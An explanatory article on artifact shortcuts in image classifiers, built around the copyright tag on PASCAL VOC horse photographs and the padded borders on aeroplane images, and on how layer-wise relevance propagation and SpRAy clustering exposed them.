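# Watermarks, overlaid text and image acquisition artifacts as shortcuts in image classifiers

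## What an artifact shortcut is and how a relevance map shows one

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "horse", "car" or "boat". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of units that each add up weighted inputs from the layer below and pass the result on. The network learns the link between pixels and categories from pictures that developers have collected with the right answers attached. A training algorithm adjusts the weights in many small steps until the scores fit those answers. Training favours any pattern in the pixels that correlates with the label, whether or not it has anything to do with the object shown.

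Some of those patterns are artifacts, which here means features of an image file that come from the image's source, capture or processing and not from the thing pictured. For example, a photograph may have a copyright line, or a plain strip that software added to make the picture square. The following sections cover source tags and watermarks, printed text and markers, padded borders, compression settings, and the traces of particular cameras and scanners. An image's provenance is the record of where it came from and what people and software did to it before it reached the dataset.

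Background, such as the water under a boat, differs from an artifact because it belongs to the scene in front of the camera. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, in *Analyzing Classifiers*, separated contextual features of this sort from artefactual ones. On PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs in twenty categories, they compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small patches across the whole image. On boats the two models scored 77.2 and 70.9 per cent in average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks the true boats above everything else. Yet the network relied mostly on the boat, and the Fisher vector model mostly on the water below it. The Fisher vector model would probably miss a boat on a trailer. Still, boats float on water outside the dataset too, whereas the copyright tag on some horse photographs,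 the paper's example of an artefactual feature, has no real connection to horses.

A ruler that a doctor lays beside a mole is a borderline case. It is physically in the scene, but it is there because of how someone took the picture, so it counts as an artifact here.

An artifact shortcut is a decision rule that uses an artifact because the artifact correlates with the label in the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "shortcut" more broadly, for any rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Researchers also call giving right answers for a wrong reason Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to read, count and calculate, tapping out its answers with a hoof. Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly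 in 98% of trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% when nobody present did. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unintentionally once the taps reached the right number.

### Why training picks up a rare tag

A tag need not be common to be worth learning. Take an invented collection of 100,000 images, of which 5% show horses. Suppose that 20% of the horse images carry a copyright tag, and 0.1% of the others do. That makes 1,000 tagged horses and 95 tagged images of something else, so the probability that a tagged image shows a horse is

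$$P(\text{horse} \mid \text{tag}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.20}{0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.001} = \frac{0.01}{0.01095} \approx 0.91$$

Only one in five horse images has the tag, but the tag is still very strong evidence of a horse because it is 200 times as frequent in horse images as in other images.

The model learns this correlation because training adjusts its weights to reduce a penalty. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. A model that uses only the overall frequency of horses gives every image a 5% chance of being one, so its penalty is about 3.0 on each horse. If it learns to answer 0.91 whenever the tag is present, the penalty falls to about 0.09 on each tagged horse. This lowers the total penalty by roughly 2,900 over the 1,000 tagged horses and raises it by about 230 over the 95 other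 tagged images. Any adjustment of the weights towards detecting the tag therefore reduces the penalty. The tag is also easy to detect, since it looks much the same in every picture while horses vary in colour, pose and distance.

According to Geirhos and colleagues, cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. In the invented collection, the tagged horses would have a penalty near zero, so they would have almost no further effect on whether the network learns what a horse looks like. More data of the same kind would not help, because ten times as many images from the same source would contain ten times as many tags, in the same proportions. Geirhos and colleagues note more generally that shortcut opportunities do not disappear just because a dataset grows.

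The rule is not a mistake from the training algorithm's side. Within that collection, a tag really does predict a horse.

### Why a test set from the same collection misses it

Developers test a classifier on images it did not see in training, usually by shuffling one collection and setting part of it aside. This is a good way to detect a model that has memorised its training images, because memorised answers do not carry over to new ones. But it cannot detect an artifact shortcut, because the shuffle spreads the artifact evenly over the training and test sets.

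With the invented numbers, a program that always answers "not a horse" is right on 95.0% of the images. Adding the rule "tag means horse" raises accuracy to 95.9% on the training images and, give or take chance, on the test images. The test therefore seems to confirm that the program has learned something about horses. But on photographs from a source that uses no tags, the rule never applies, so the program finds no horses and its accuracy falls back to 95.0% (if horses are as common there).

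Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the same thing by training a three-layer network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with the same layout well, but its accuracy fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules fitted the original pictures equally well: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller than the stars). Testing on more pictures generated in the same way could not have distinguished these rules, however many were used.

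An external test set, made of images from a source that contributed nothing to the training data, can help distinguish a classifier that relies on an artifact from one that doesn't. But a new source differs from the old one in many ways at once, so a drop in accuracy indicates a problem without identifying its cause. And if the external set shares the artifact, for instance because both collections drew on the same picture agency, accuracy can stay high and the shortcut can go unnoticed.

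The removal and insertion test is more direct. The tester deletes the suspected artifact from images that have it, or adds it to images that lack it, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged, and measures the change in the prediction. Pfungst did much the same with the horse Hans. He fitted large blinders, and Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials where he could see the questioner, against 6% where he certainly could not. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, concludes that animal researchers should at least run control trials in which the cue cannot reach the subject. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, ran both versions of the test on a classifier, cutting a tag out of horse pictures and pasting one onto a picture of a car.

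Removing the artifact measures how much a prediction depends on it in the pictures where it occurs, while inserting it tests whether it can produce the prediction without the object. A model that uses both the tag and the animal may still predict "horse" after the tag is removed, so the tester has to check the score as well as the label. Editing can also introduce a new pattern, such as a blank rectangle where the tag was, so a sensible control is to blank out a patch of the same size elsewhere in the picture.

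The larger difficulty is that someone must already suspect the tag. People rarely check the corners of the pictures in a dataset of thousands, let alone millions.

### Attribution maps and layer-wise relevance propagation

An attribution map can help someone suspect a shortcut. It is an image that shows how much each pixel contributed to one prediction. Early methods used the gradient, which measures how strongly the output would react to a small change in each pixel. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that this describes how the output varies around the image, not why it has the value it has. A pixel may have contributed a great deal to the score even if changing it slightly would make little difference.

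Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the value itself and divides it up. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method, and its attribution maps go by the name of relevance maps. Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for one category on image $x$. In the usual procedure, described in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), this is the raw score before the softmax step, which converts the scores of all categories into probabilities. LRP assigns each pixel $p$ a relevance $R_p$ such that

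$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Under the conservation rule, the pixel scores add up to the output. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the category and negative relevance as evidence against it. The total must stay the same at every layer as relevance passes from the output back to the pixels.

To see how the division works, consider what a neuron does in the ordinary forward direction. Neuron $j$ receives activations $x_i$ from the neurons below and multiplies each by a weight $w_{ij}$, which gives the contributions $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$. It adds them up, together with a constant $b_j$ (the bias), to get $z_j$, and passes on some function of $z_j$. LRP runs backwards over the same connections. Once neuron $j$ has its relevance $R_j$, it hands a share to each input in proportion to that input's contribution:

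$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j$$

Here $\mathrm{sign}(z_j)$ is $+1$ if $z_j$ is zero or positive and $-1$ if it is negative. The relevance of an input neuron is the sum of its shares from all the neurons it feeds in the layer above, $R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$. The same rule then divides $R_i$ among that neuron's own inputs, and so on down to the pixels.

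The formula is called the epsilon rule after the small positive number $\varepsilon$. Without $\varepsilon$, the shares could become very large when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel, because $z_j$ is then close to zero.

Suppose, with invented values, that a neuron somewhere in the middle of a horse classifier has received relevance 4 from the layer above. It has three inputs and no bias. One input responds to letter-like strokes, another to a four-legged outline, and the last to indoor furniture, which counts against a horse. (Real neurons are seldom so easy to name.)

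| Input | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Relevance, ε = 0 | Relevance, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-like strokes | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Four-legged outline | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Indoor furniture | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Sum | | | 8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

With $\varepsilon = 0$, the strokes get $6/8$ of 4, which is 3.0, and the three shares add up to 4. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the denominator rises from 8 to 10, the shares add up to 3.2, and the stabiliser absorbs the remaining 0.8. A bias of 2 would absorb the same amount with $\varepsilon = 0$. Strict conservation therefore fails whenever $\varepsilon$ is above zero, as *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* (2016) acknowledges, and Bach and colleagues show that a very large $\varepsilon$ absorbs all the relevance.

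This loss of relevance is useful because weakly activated paths lose a larger share. When $\varepsilon$ is 2, a neuron whose contributions add up to 8 keeps 80% of its relevance, but one whose contributions add up to 0.5 keeps only 20%. Larger values of $\varepsilon$ therefore leave a sparser map.

Because relevance scores are additive, one can sum them over any region. If the score for "horse" is 10 and the pixels of a corner tag have a total relevance of 7, the map attributes 70% of the score to the tag. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Lapuschkin and colleagues used relevance to measure reliance on context. They divided the average relevance of pixels outside the box that annotators had drawn around the object by the average inside it. For boats the ratio was 1.08 in the Fisher vector model and 0.28 in the neural network, so the Fisher vector model relied more on the surrounding water and the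 network more on the boat itself. To test the Fisher vector model's maps, they scrambled image regions with random noise, beginning with the most relevant, and the score fell faster than when they scrambled regions in random order.

### What a relevance map leaves open

That check supports the claim that the bright pixels matter to the model, but it does not show why. A model could produce a bright corner by responding to particular letters, to any fine high-contrast pattern, or to a light patch on a dark background, and only further experiments with altered tags could distinguish these. Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge that a complete explanation would trace the whole causal chain from input to output, and that no available method does this.

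Bach and colleagues also warn that many different decompositions satisfy the conservation rule, and that a decomposition can satisfy it and still be meaningless. In the example above, one could ignore the signs of the contributions and divide the relevance of 4 in the proportions 6, 3 and 1. The shares would be 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4, which add up to 4, but the furniture would now appear as evidence for a horse. The map therefore depends partly on the choice of propagation rule. Each map also explains only one image, so the 2019 paper adds spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the maps of many images. Whether these methods find artifacts that nobody suspects is a separate and harder question.

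A relevance map also cannot show whether a feature is legitimate, because it marks relevant water under a boat and a relevant copyright tag in the same colour. To call the water context and the tag an artifact, a person has to know what the images are for and how they were collected.

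## The copyright tag in PASCAL VOC horse photographs

The 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC contains 9,963 photographs. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they came from an automatic crawl of Flickr, and the horse pictures were especially likely to have a copyright watermark. About one fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test sets have copyright text at the bottom or in the bottom left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues trace these pictures to a single horse-themed image site. ViRelAy's *Analyzing Machine Learning Classifiers and Datasets*, a guide to software for browsing attribution maps, describes several small groups of horse pictures, each with its own copyright notice. The site's notices may have varied, perhaps by photographer or event, but this is a guess.

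Lapuschkin and colleagues came across the tag in 2016, during their comparison of a Fisher vector classifier with a deep neural network.

### How the Fisher vector classifier works

The Fisher vector classifier turns a photograph into a very long list of numbers and takes a weighted sum of them. It first shrinks the picture until the longer side has at most 480 pixels and converts it to grey. It then describes tens of thousands of small overlapping patches with SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions in each cell of a four-by-four grid. This gives 128 numbers per patch. The cells are 4 to 10 pixels wide, so the patches are 16 to 40 pixels wide, small enough to isolate a few letters of a caption. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, then reduces the 128 numbers to 80.

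The classifier next compares every patch with 256 typical kinds of patch. These come from a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model that treats the patches in the training images as a blend of 256 overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Take a patch with description $l$ and a cluster $k$ with centre $\mu_k$ and spread $\sigma_k$, which accounts for a share $\pi_k$ of all patches. The classifier computes

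$$\Psi_{\mu_k}(l) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi_k}}\,\gamma_k(l)\,\frac{l-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\gamma_k(l)$, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the patch belongs to the cluster. The result is 80 numbers that record how the patch departs from the typical one. Another 80 numbers compare the squared departure with the cluster's spread, and one more records the degree of membership. With 161 numbers for each of 256 clusters, the list has 41,216 entries. The classifier averages these entries over all the patches in an area, and the averaged list is the Fisher vector of that area.

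Averaging discards the positions of the patches. To recover some of that information, the classifier computes a separate Fisher vector for each of eight areas: the whole image, three horizontal strips and four quarters. It joins the eight vectors into one of about 330,000 numbers, replaces each number with the square root of its absolute value, keeping the sign, and rescales the result to a standard length. For each of the twenty categories, a separate linear support vector machine then multiplies every number by a learned weight and adds up the products. Each machine separates its category from everything else, so the same picture can count as both a car and a horse.

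The division into areas explains how a small tag in a corner can have so much influence. If a tag accounts for 1.5% of the patches in a photograph and lies entirely in the bottom left quarter, it accounts for 6% of the patches in that quarter and 4.5% of those in the bottom strip. More importantly, the support vector machine has separate weights for each area. Letter-like strokes also appear on buses, bottles and shop fronts, so they are generally poor evidence of a horse. In this dataset they are much better evidence when they appear in the bottom left, and the machine can give them a high weight there without giving them any weight elsewhere. The square root probably helps too, because it narrows the gap between large and small entries: 0.64 is sixteen times 0.04, but its square root is four times as large.

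### Nearly equal scores on horses

For comparison, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a deep network that had already learned to classify ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand categories. They fine-tuned it on PASCAL VOC, which means that they continued its training on the new pictures and categories. They then tested both models on the 2007 test set and reported average precision for each category, including these six animals:

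| Category | Fisher vector (%) | Deep network (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | 1.15 |
| Cat | 59.92 | 81.10 | 21.18 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | 24.46 |
| Cow | 47.60 | 61.10 | 13.50 |
| Bird | 45.90 | 80.77 | 34.87 |
| Dog | 42.28 | 76.17 | 33.89 |
| Mean of all 20 categories | 59.99 | 72.12 | 12.13 |

(The caption in the 2016 paper gives the Fisher vector mean as 55.99, which is presumably a misprint, since the twenty scores in the table average 59.99. The network's twenty scores average 71.76, slightly below the reported 72.12.)

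The older model almost matched the network on horses, although it was far behind on every other animal. Anyone who saw only the horse scores would probably have concluded that both models recognised horses about equally well. The horse result looks odd in hindsight, but it could have an innocent explanation, such as horses being easier to recognise by texture or setting.

The tag cannot account for the whole score either, because four fifths of the horse pictures don't have one. If a model ranked every tagged horse first and ordered everything else at random, its average precision would be only about 30%, assuming that one picture in twenty shows a horse. The Fisher vector model must have had other ways to find horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that many of the remaining horse pictures came from riding tournaments, and that the model treated the hurdles, which are context rather than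 an artifact, as evidence of a horse.

### The tag in the relevance maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues revealed the difference between the models by computing relevance maps with LRP, which they had to extend for the Fisher vector model. The last step of that model is a weighted sum, so the relevance of each entry of the Fisher vector is its weight times its value, plus an equal share of the constant term. The epsilon rule then passes this relevance from the entries to the patches. Each patch spreads its relevance evenly over the pixels it covers, because a SIFT description does not record individual pixels. The resulting maps are coarser than those of the network, and a bright region may include some of the area around the feature that caused it.

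For a horse photograph with a copyright tag, the network's relevance map highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector map put almost all of its relevance in the bottom left corner, where the copyright text appears.

Because a single map could be unrepresentative, Lapuschkin and colleagues also averaged the maps over a random sample of 47 to 177 pictures, depending on the category and model. The averaged Fisher vector map for horses was bright along the bottom and in the bottom left corner, while the network's was bright around the centre. This shows that the corner mattered in more than one picture, but not necessarily in most of them, because a very strong response in a fifth of the pictures would also leave a bright corner in the average.

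The outside-inside relevance ratio clearly separated the two models on boats but was much less revealing on horses. It was 0.40 for the Fisher vector model and 0.28 for the network, and the Fisher vector model had higher ratios on seven other categories. One likely reason is that the published figure is an average over all horse pictures. If the ratio were 1.5 in the fifth of pictures with the tag and 0.2 in the rest, the average would be only 0.46, which would not stand out. A tag inside the box around a large horse would also count as part of the object.

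### Removing and inserting the tag

The maps led Lapuschkin and colleagues to suspect that the Fisher vector model relied on the copyright tag, so they tested this by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph that the model had classified correctly, the model no longer detected a horse. The strong relevance in the corner vanished while the rest of the map stayed the same, so the evidence from the horse itself had been too weak to produce the right answer without the tag. The same edit barely changed the network's prediction or map.

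The insertion test used a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, which the Fisher vector model correctly classified as containing no horse. Adding the tag made the model classify the picture as a horse. The tag may not have this effect against every background, because the model also uses surroundings, and in another example it counted grass as evidence for sheep. A car on a city street would therefore have been a harder test.

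These experiments involve a handful of pictures that the researchers chose as illustrations. In 2019 they added a comparison that covers all the horse pictures in the test set. They divided the pictures into those with a tag and those without, and measured each group's recall, which is the share of horses that the model finds. The Fisher vector model's recall was considerably higher on the tagged pictures, while the network's was much the same in both groups. (They plot the values without printing the figures.)

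Comparing groups is weaker evidence than editing, because the tagged pictures share a source and may differ from the others in more than the tag. For example, in the same analysis the network's recall was higher on pictures with hurdles, but its relevance maps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees, not the hurdles. Pictures with hurdles often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and the network found horses in that view particularly well. A difference of this kind is a less plausible explanation for the tag result, since easier pictures should probably have raised the network's recall as well.

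Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the Fisher vector model would probably fail to detect horses in real-world data. That may be too strong, because the model's test score depended mostly on horses without a tag. But many of those horses were at tournaments, so the model's average precision on horses in fields, with no text or hurdles nearby, could still be much lower than 80.45%. Removing the tag from every tagged test picture and recomputing the average precision would have directly measured how much the tag contributed to the score.

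### Why nobody reported the tag for almost a decade

The 2007 photographs were a standard benchmark for years, but Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the artifact went undetected for almost a decade. They argue that it would probably still be undetected without methods such as LRP, and take this as clear evidence that observing a model's behaviour is not enough to understand it.

Nobody seems to have connected the tags with the predictions until 2016. It is hard to know whether anyone had noticed the tags before then. Lapuschkin and colleagues only suppose that no one had, and the text is visible to anyone who looks at the corner of the picture. An annotator may have seen the tags and thought nothing of them, because the job was to mark horses.

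The claim that the tag would have stayed hidden is harder to support because it is counterfactual. Someone who sorted the pictures by the Fisher vector model's score might have noticed the same lettering repeatedly near the top. But a check based on scores can easily miss the tag. When the researchers compared the two models category by category, a method others had used to find differences between networks and primates, the comparison singled out birds, dogs and sheep, where the scores were far apart, and gave no reason to look at horses. The relevance maps gave the researchers the idea of comparing recall with and without the tag, which confirmed its effect from predictions alone. Later, clustering many maps with a method described in the next section separated the tagged pictures into their own groups.

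### Why the deep network ignored the tag

Deep networks have replaced the Fisher vector model, which is now mainly of historical interest, and a benchmark of under ten thousand photographs is tiny by current standards. It is more useful to ask what kept the network from relying on the copyright tag.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that pooling by area encourages the Fisher vector model to concentrate on whichever part of its input correlates best with the label. The 2007 training set is also small and lacks diversity, which makes such biases more likely. The network, by contrast, had already learned from ImageNet, whose categories include zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses), so fine-tuning mostly had to match existing features to new category names. In their 2016 paper they also suggested that a network that recognises objects well needs context less, and that learning many categories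 together favours natural image features over low-level ones such as copyright text.

They did not test these reasons separately, for instance with a Fisher vector model that did not divide the image into areas, or a network trained only on the 2007 photographs. They did compare three ImageNet networks and found that the deepest, GoogLeNet, used the least context. But that result covers context in general, not tags specifically, and they note that the types of layer may matter as well as the depth.

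Two other differences between the models complicate the comparison. The Fisher vector model was trained on the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, whereas the network was fine-tuned on the 2012 edition, so the tag may have appeared less often in the network's fine-tuning images. The network also received smaller images, scaled to 256 pixels on the longer side and then cropped to 227, which makes small lettering harder to distinguish. Lapuschkin and colleagues mention low resolution as a reason the network ignored the texture of sheep's wool, and the same could apply to a line of text.

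Later experiments suggest that deep networks can rely on the tag. In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), a Bayesian version of LRP assigned the tag high relevance in VGG16, a deep network trained on the 2007 photographs. This method treats the network's weights as uncertain and draws many slightly different sets of them, producing a relevance map of each picture for every set. The tag still stood out at the 5th percentile for each pixel, the value that 95% of the maps exceed, so the result did not depend on one particular set of weights. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) also reports high relevance for the tag, along with the rider, in two horse pictures.

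Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, found a similar effect in an anomaly detector, a network that learns what normal images look like and gives high scores to whatever differs from them. The normal images came from ImageNet and the anomalies were PASCAL VOC horses, so the detector should have highlighted the horses. In some pictures it instead gave the highest scores to the tag, and in others to bars, grids and fences. This finding does not depend on LRP, because the detector's output is itself a coarse map whose entries add up to the score. However, the tag was especially useful in this set-up, because the network only had to tell horse pictures in one collection from the pictures in another.

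These three studies show maps for only a few pictures, and their networks differ from the 2016 network in design and training, and in one case also in task. They make it unlikely that depth alone protects a network, but they do not identify what protected the 2016 one. Lapuschkin and colleagues initially found none of the Fisher vector model's shortcomings in the 2016 network, but when they later clustered its relevance maps, they found that it used a different shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes partly by the padding that their own software had added to the edges of the pictures.

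## The padded borders of PASCAL VOC aeroplane photographs

The deep network that ignored the copyright tag accepts only square pictures, and most photographs are not square. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a common solution, scaling each photograph to 256 pixels on its longest side and then making it square by repeating the pixels at the edge. For fine-tuning, they cut five squares of 227 by 227 pixels from the result, one at each corner and one in the centre, and added a mirror image of each. This turned 11,530 photographs into 115,300 training images.

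Scaling reduces a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels to 256 by 192, so the code has to add 64 rows, or 32 at the top and 32 at the bottom if it divides them equally. The central square that the network receives keeps 35 of these rows, about 15% of its height. Each added row is a copy of the nearest edge row of the photograph. Where a tree or a roof touches the edge, the copies form vertical stripes, while clear sky produces a smooth blue band. Photographs of flying aeroplanes often have sky at the edges, so smooth bands were correlated with the label "aeroplane".

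In 2016, nothing suggested a problem with the aeroplane category. The network's average precision on aeroplanes was 88.08%, its second-highest for any category, and aeroplanes were among the categories for which it used the least context. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that such networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its surroundings.

### How SpRAy groups relevance maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered the role of the bands later, with SpRAy, their method for clustering relevance maps. It takes one category at a time:

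1. Compute a relevance map for each picture.
2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell, so that 400 numbers describe the map.
3. Link each map to the $k$ maps most similar to it, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of pictures. For 200 pictures, $k$ is about 5.
4. Write the links as a matrix called the graph Laplacian and compute its eigenvalues.
5. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, called an eigengap, to estimate the number of clusters.
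6. Assign the maps to clusters with a standard method such as k-means, using the eigenvectors that belong to the eigenvalues.
7. If a picture would help, draw the maps as points on a plane with t-SNE, a technique that places similar items close together.

Shrinking the maps speeds up the computation and makes the result more robust. Lapuschkin and colleagues obtained qualitatively the same results with grids of 5, 10 and 50 cells per side.

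The link between eigenvalues and clusters comes from the way the Laplacian is built. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if a link joins maps $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. Let $d_i$ be the number of links of map $i$, and let $D$ be the matrix with these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Laplacian is $L = D - W$. If one assigns any number $f_i$ to each map, then

$$f^\top L f = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2$$

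The right-hand side sums the squared differences across all links, so it is zero only if linked maps always have the same number. If every map connects to every other through some chain of links, all the numbers must be equal. If the maps fall into two groups with no link between them, the numbers can be 1 in one group and 0 in the other, and the sum is still zero. Each separate group therefore adds one zero eigenvalue. If a few links join two groups, one of the zeros becomes a small positive number.

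Lapuschkin and colleagues used the normalised Laplacian, $D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2}$, which allows comparisons between categories with different numbers of pictures. The table gives its eigenvalues for three invented sets of six maps.

| Links between the six maps | Eigenvalues | Eigengap |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of three, with no link between them | 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | After the second |
| Two groups of three, with one link between them | 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5, 1.63 | After the second |
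| Every map linked to every other | 0, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | After the first |

The position of the gap gives the number of clusters, two in the first two cases and one in the last. The method is less reliable when clusters overlap. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) warns that the eigengap gives ambiguous results for ambiguous data, and Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with points drawn from four bell-shaped distributions. There was an obvious gap after the fourth eigenvalue when the distributions were narrow, but no clear gap when they overlapped considerably.

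### Four strategies for horses

Lapuschkin and colleagues first ran SpRAy on a case where they knew the answer, the Fisher vector model's horse pictures. The eigenvalues had clear gaps after the third and the fourth, and the maps fell into four groups:

- pictures in which the model responded to a horse and rider;
- upright pictures in which it responded to the copyright tag;
- wide pictures in which it responded to the copyright tag;
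- pictures in which it responded to hurdles and other riding equipment.

The tag probably formed two groups because the grid records where relevance lies, and fitting upright and wide maps into the same square grid distorts them differently.

Clustering the photographs themselves did not isolate the tag. The largest gap between eigenvalues came after the first, which indicates a single cluster, and the pictures were arranged by scene and colour. A tag covers few pixels, so it has little effect on the similarity of two photographs, but it can dominate the similarity of two relevance maps. The deep network's horse maps also formed a single cluster, as expected if the network did not use the tag.

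SpRAy formed the groups automatically, but a person still had to look at the pictures in a group to see that they shared a copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues' statement that SpRAy summarised the strategies "without any human interaction" is therefore true only of the grouping. The eigenvalues can also miss a group. In the Fisher vector model's aeroplane maps, the t-SNE picture showed a strong response to plain background, especially in the top left quarter, which was much less apparent from the eigenvalues. The guide to ViRelAy reports something similar for the horse maps, where the t-SNE picture was more informative than the k-means clusters.

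### The border cluster for aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked all twenty categories by their second eigenvalue to decide which to inspect. A low value means at least one group of maps is only weakly linked to the rest. Horses came first for the Fisher vector model but only sixth for the deep network. Aeroplanes came third for the network and had unusually large gaps between several of their smallest eigenvalues.

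Some of this structure was harmless, since the photographs show aeroplanes either in flight against a clear blue sky or on the ground at airports. But one small cluster of the network's maps had strong relevance along the top and bottom borders, where the preprocessing code had added copied rows.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had previously inspected maps for all twenty categories by hand without noticing this. They don't explain why, but the bands were easy to overlook because they look like a continuation of the sky, and the maps also highlighted the aeroplane in the middle. A bright edge in one map may seem like noise until many maps show the same edge. Later, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy with a score for how clearly clusters separate, to search the much larger ImageNet collection.

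### Six ways to square a picture

The network might have used the sky as context, so a bright border does not prove that the padding influenced the prediction. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore made the test photographs square in six ways and compared the network's scores for "aeroplane", using the copied border from their usual preprocessing as the baseline. They chart the average changes without printing the values, but they describe the main differences.

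| Method | What it does | Average score on aeroplane pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Copied border | Repeats the edge pixels | Baseline |
| Sky blue | Adds bands of one blue, taken from a test picture | Slightly lower |
| Crop | Cuts out the largest central square and adds nothing | Lower than with sky blue |
| Mirror | Reflects the neighbouring part of the picture | Lower than the baseline |
| Random colour | Adds bands of one randomly chosen colour | Considerably lower than with sky blue |
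| Random noise | Gives every added pixel a random value | Lowest |

Both smoothness and colour seem to matter. Bands of a random colour are as smooth as sky-blue ones but reduced the score considerably more. Noise, which is not smooth, reduced it the most. In an example picture, noise also removed the relevance at the border but left the centre of the map almost unchanged. In the two aeroplane pictures that Lapuschkin and colleagues show, sky-blue bands raised the score slightly above the baseline, although the blue did not match the real sky.

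Some of the drops could have other causes. Cropping a wide photograph can cut off the nose or tail of an aeroplane. Noise is unlike anything in the training pictures, so it might lower the network's scores for any category, and the experiment measured only the score for "aeroplane".

The test on pictures without aeroplanes is more convincing because changing the border cannot cut off part of an aeroplane. Mirroring, cropping and noise again gave lower aeroplane scores than the copied border, whereas bands of a suitable uniform colour raised the score by a comparatively large amount. This is a form of insertion test, since the bands added evidence for an absent object.

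Lapuschkin and colleagues then separated about 3,800 wide pictures, which need bands at the top and bottom, from about 900 upright ones, which need them at the sides. Uniform bands raised the aeroplane score more in the wide pictures. This matches the relevance maps, which were brightest at the top and bottom. The researchers suggest that photographers tilt the camera upwards to photograph something in the sky, which keeps roofs and other objects near the ground out of the frame.

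The experiment measured the network's scores but not whether it detected an aeroplane. If a picture of a bus starts with a strongly negative score for "aeroplane", a smooth band can raise the score without causing a detection. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that the network might produce many false alarms on pictures from a camera pointed at the sky, but they did not test this.

They also conclude from the low outside-inside relevance ratio for aeroplanes that the network does not mainly depend on the border to recognise them. Padding always lies outside the box around the object, so heavy reliance on it across the category should have raised the ratio. As with the horse tag, though, this average could hide much heavier reliance in a small group such as the border cluster.

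### Preprocessing code as part of provenance

The researchers' own code added the blue bands when it prepared photographs for the network. Unlike the copyright tag, the bands were not in the files that the PASCAL VOC organisers distributed, so examining every file in the dataset would not have revealed them. An account of provenance therefore has to include the laboratory's code, even routine details such as how it makes pictures square.

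An external test set would probably not have exposed this shortcut either, because the same code would pad the new photographs and give those of flying aeroplanes the same smooth bands. The problem could appear when someone else uses the network, which Lapuschkin and colleagues published in the Caffe Model Zoo, a public collection of trained networks. A user who crops pictures instead of padding them would, on average, get lower aeroplane scores for no obvious reason.

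Convolutional networks also commonly pad data internally by adding zeros around it at each layer. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) estimates that 1% to 3% of a model's complexity goes into the resulting edge bias.

*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) examines another routine preprocessing step, in which software removes everything except the brain from a magnetic resonance scan. The researchers trained networks to distinguish 990 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from 990 scans of people without it. Average accuracy was 81.6% with skull-stripping and 71.1% without it. They then converted the stripped scans to pure black and white, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter, and accuracy was still between 78.1% and 81.6%, depending on the threshold. Relevance maps were brightest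 at the edge of the brain, where stripping creates a sharp outline.

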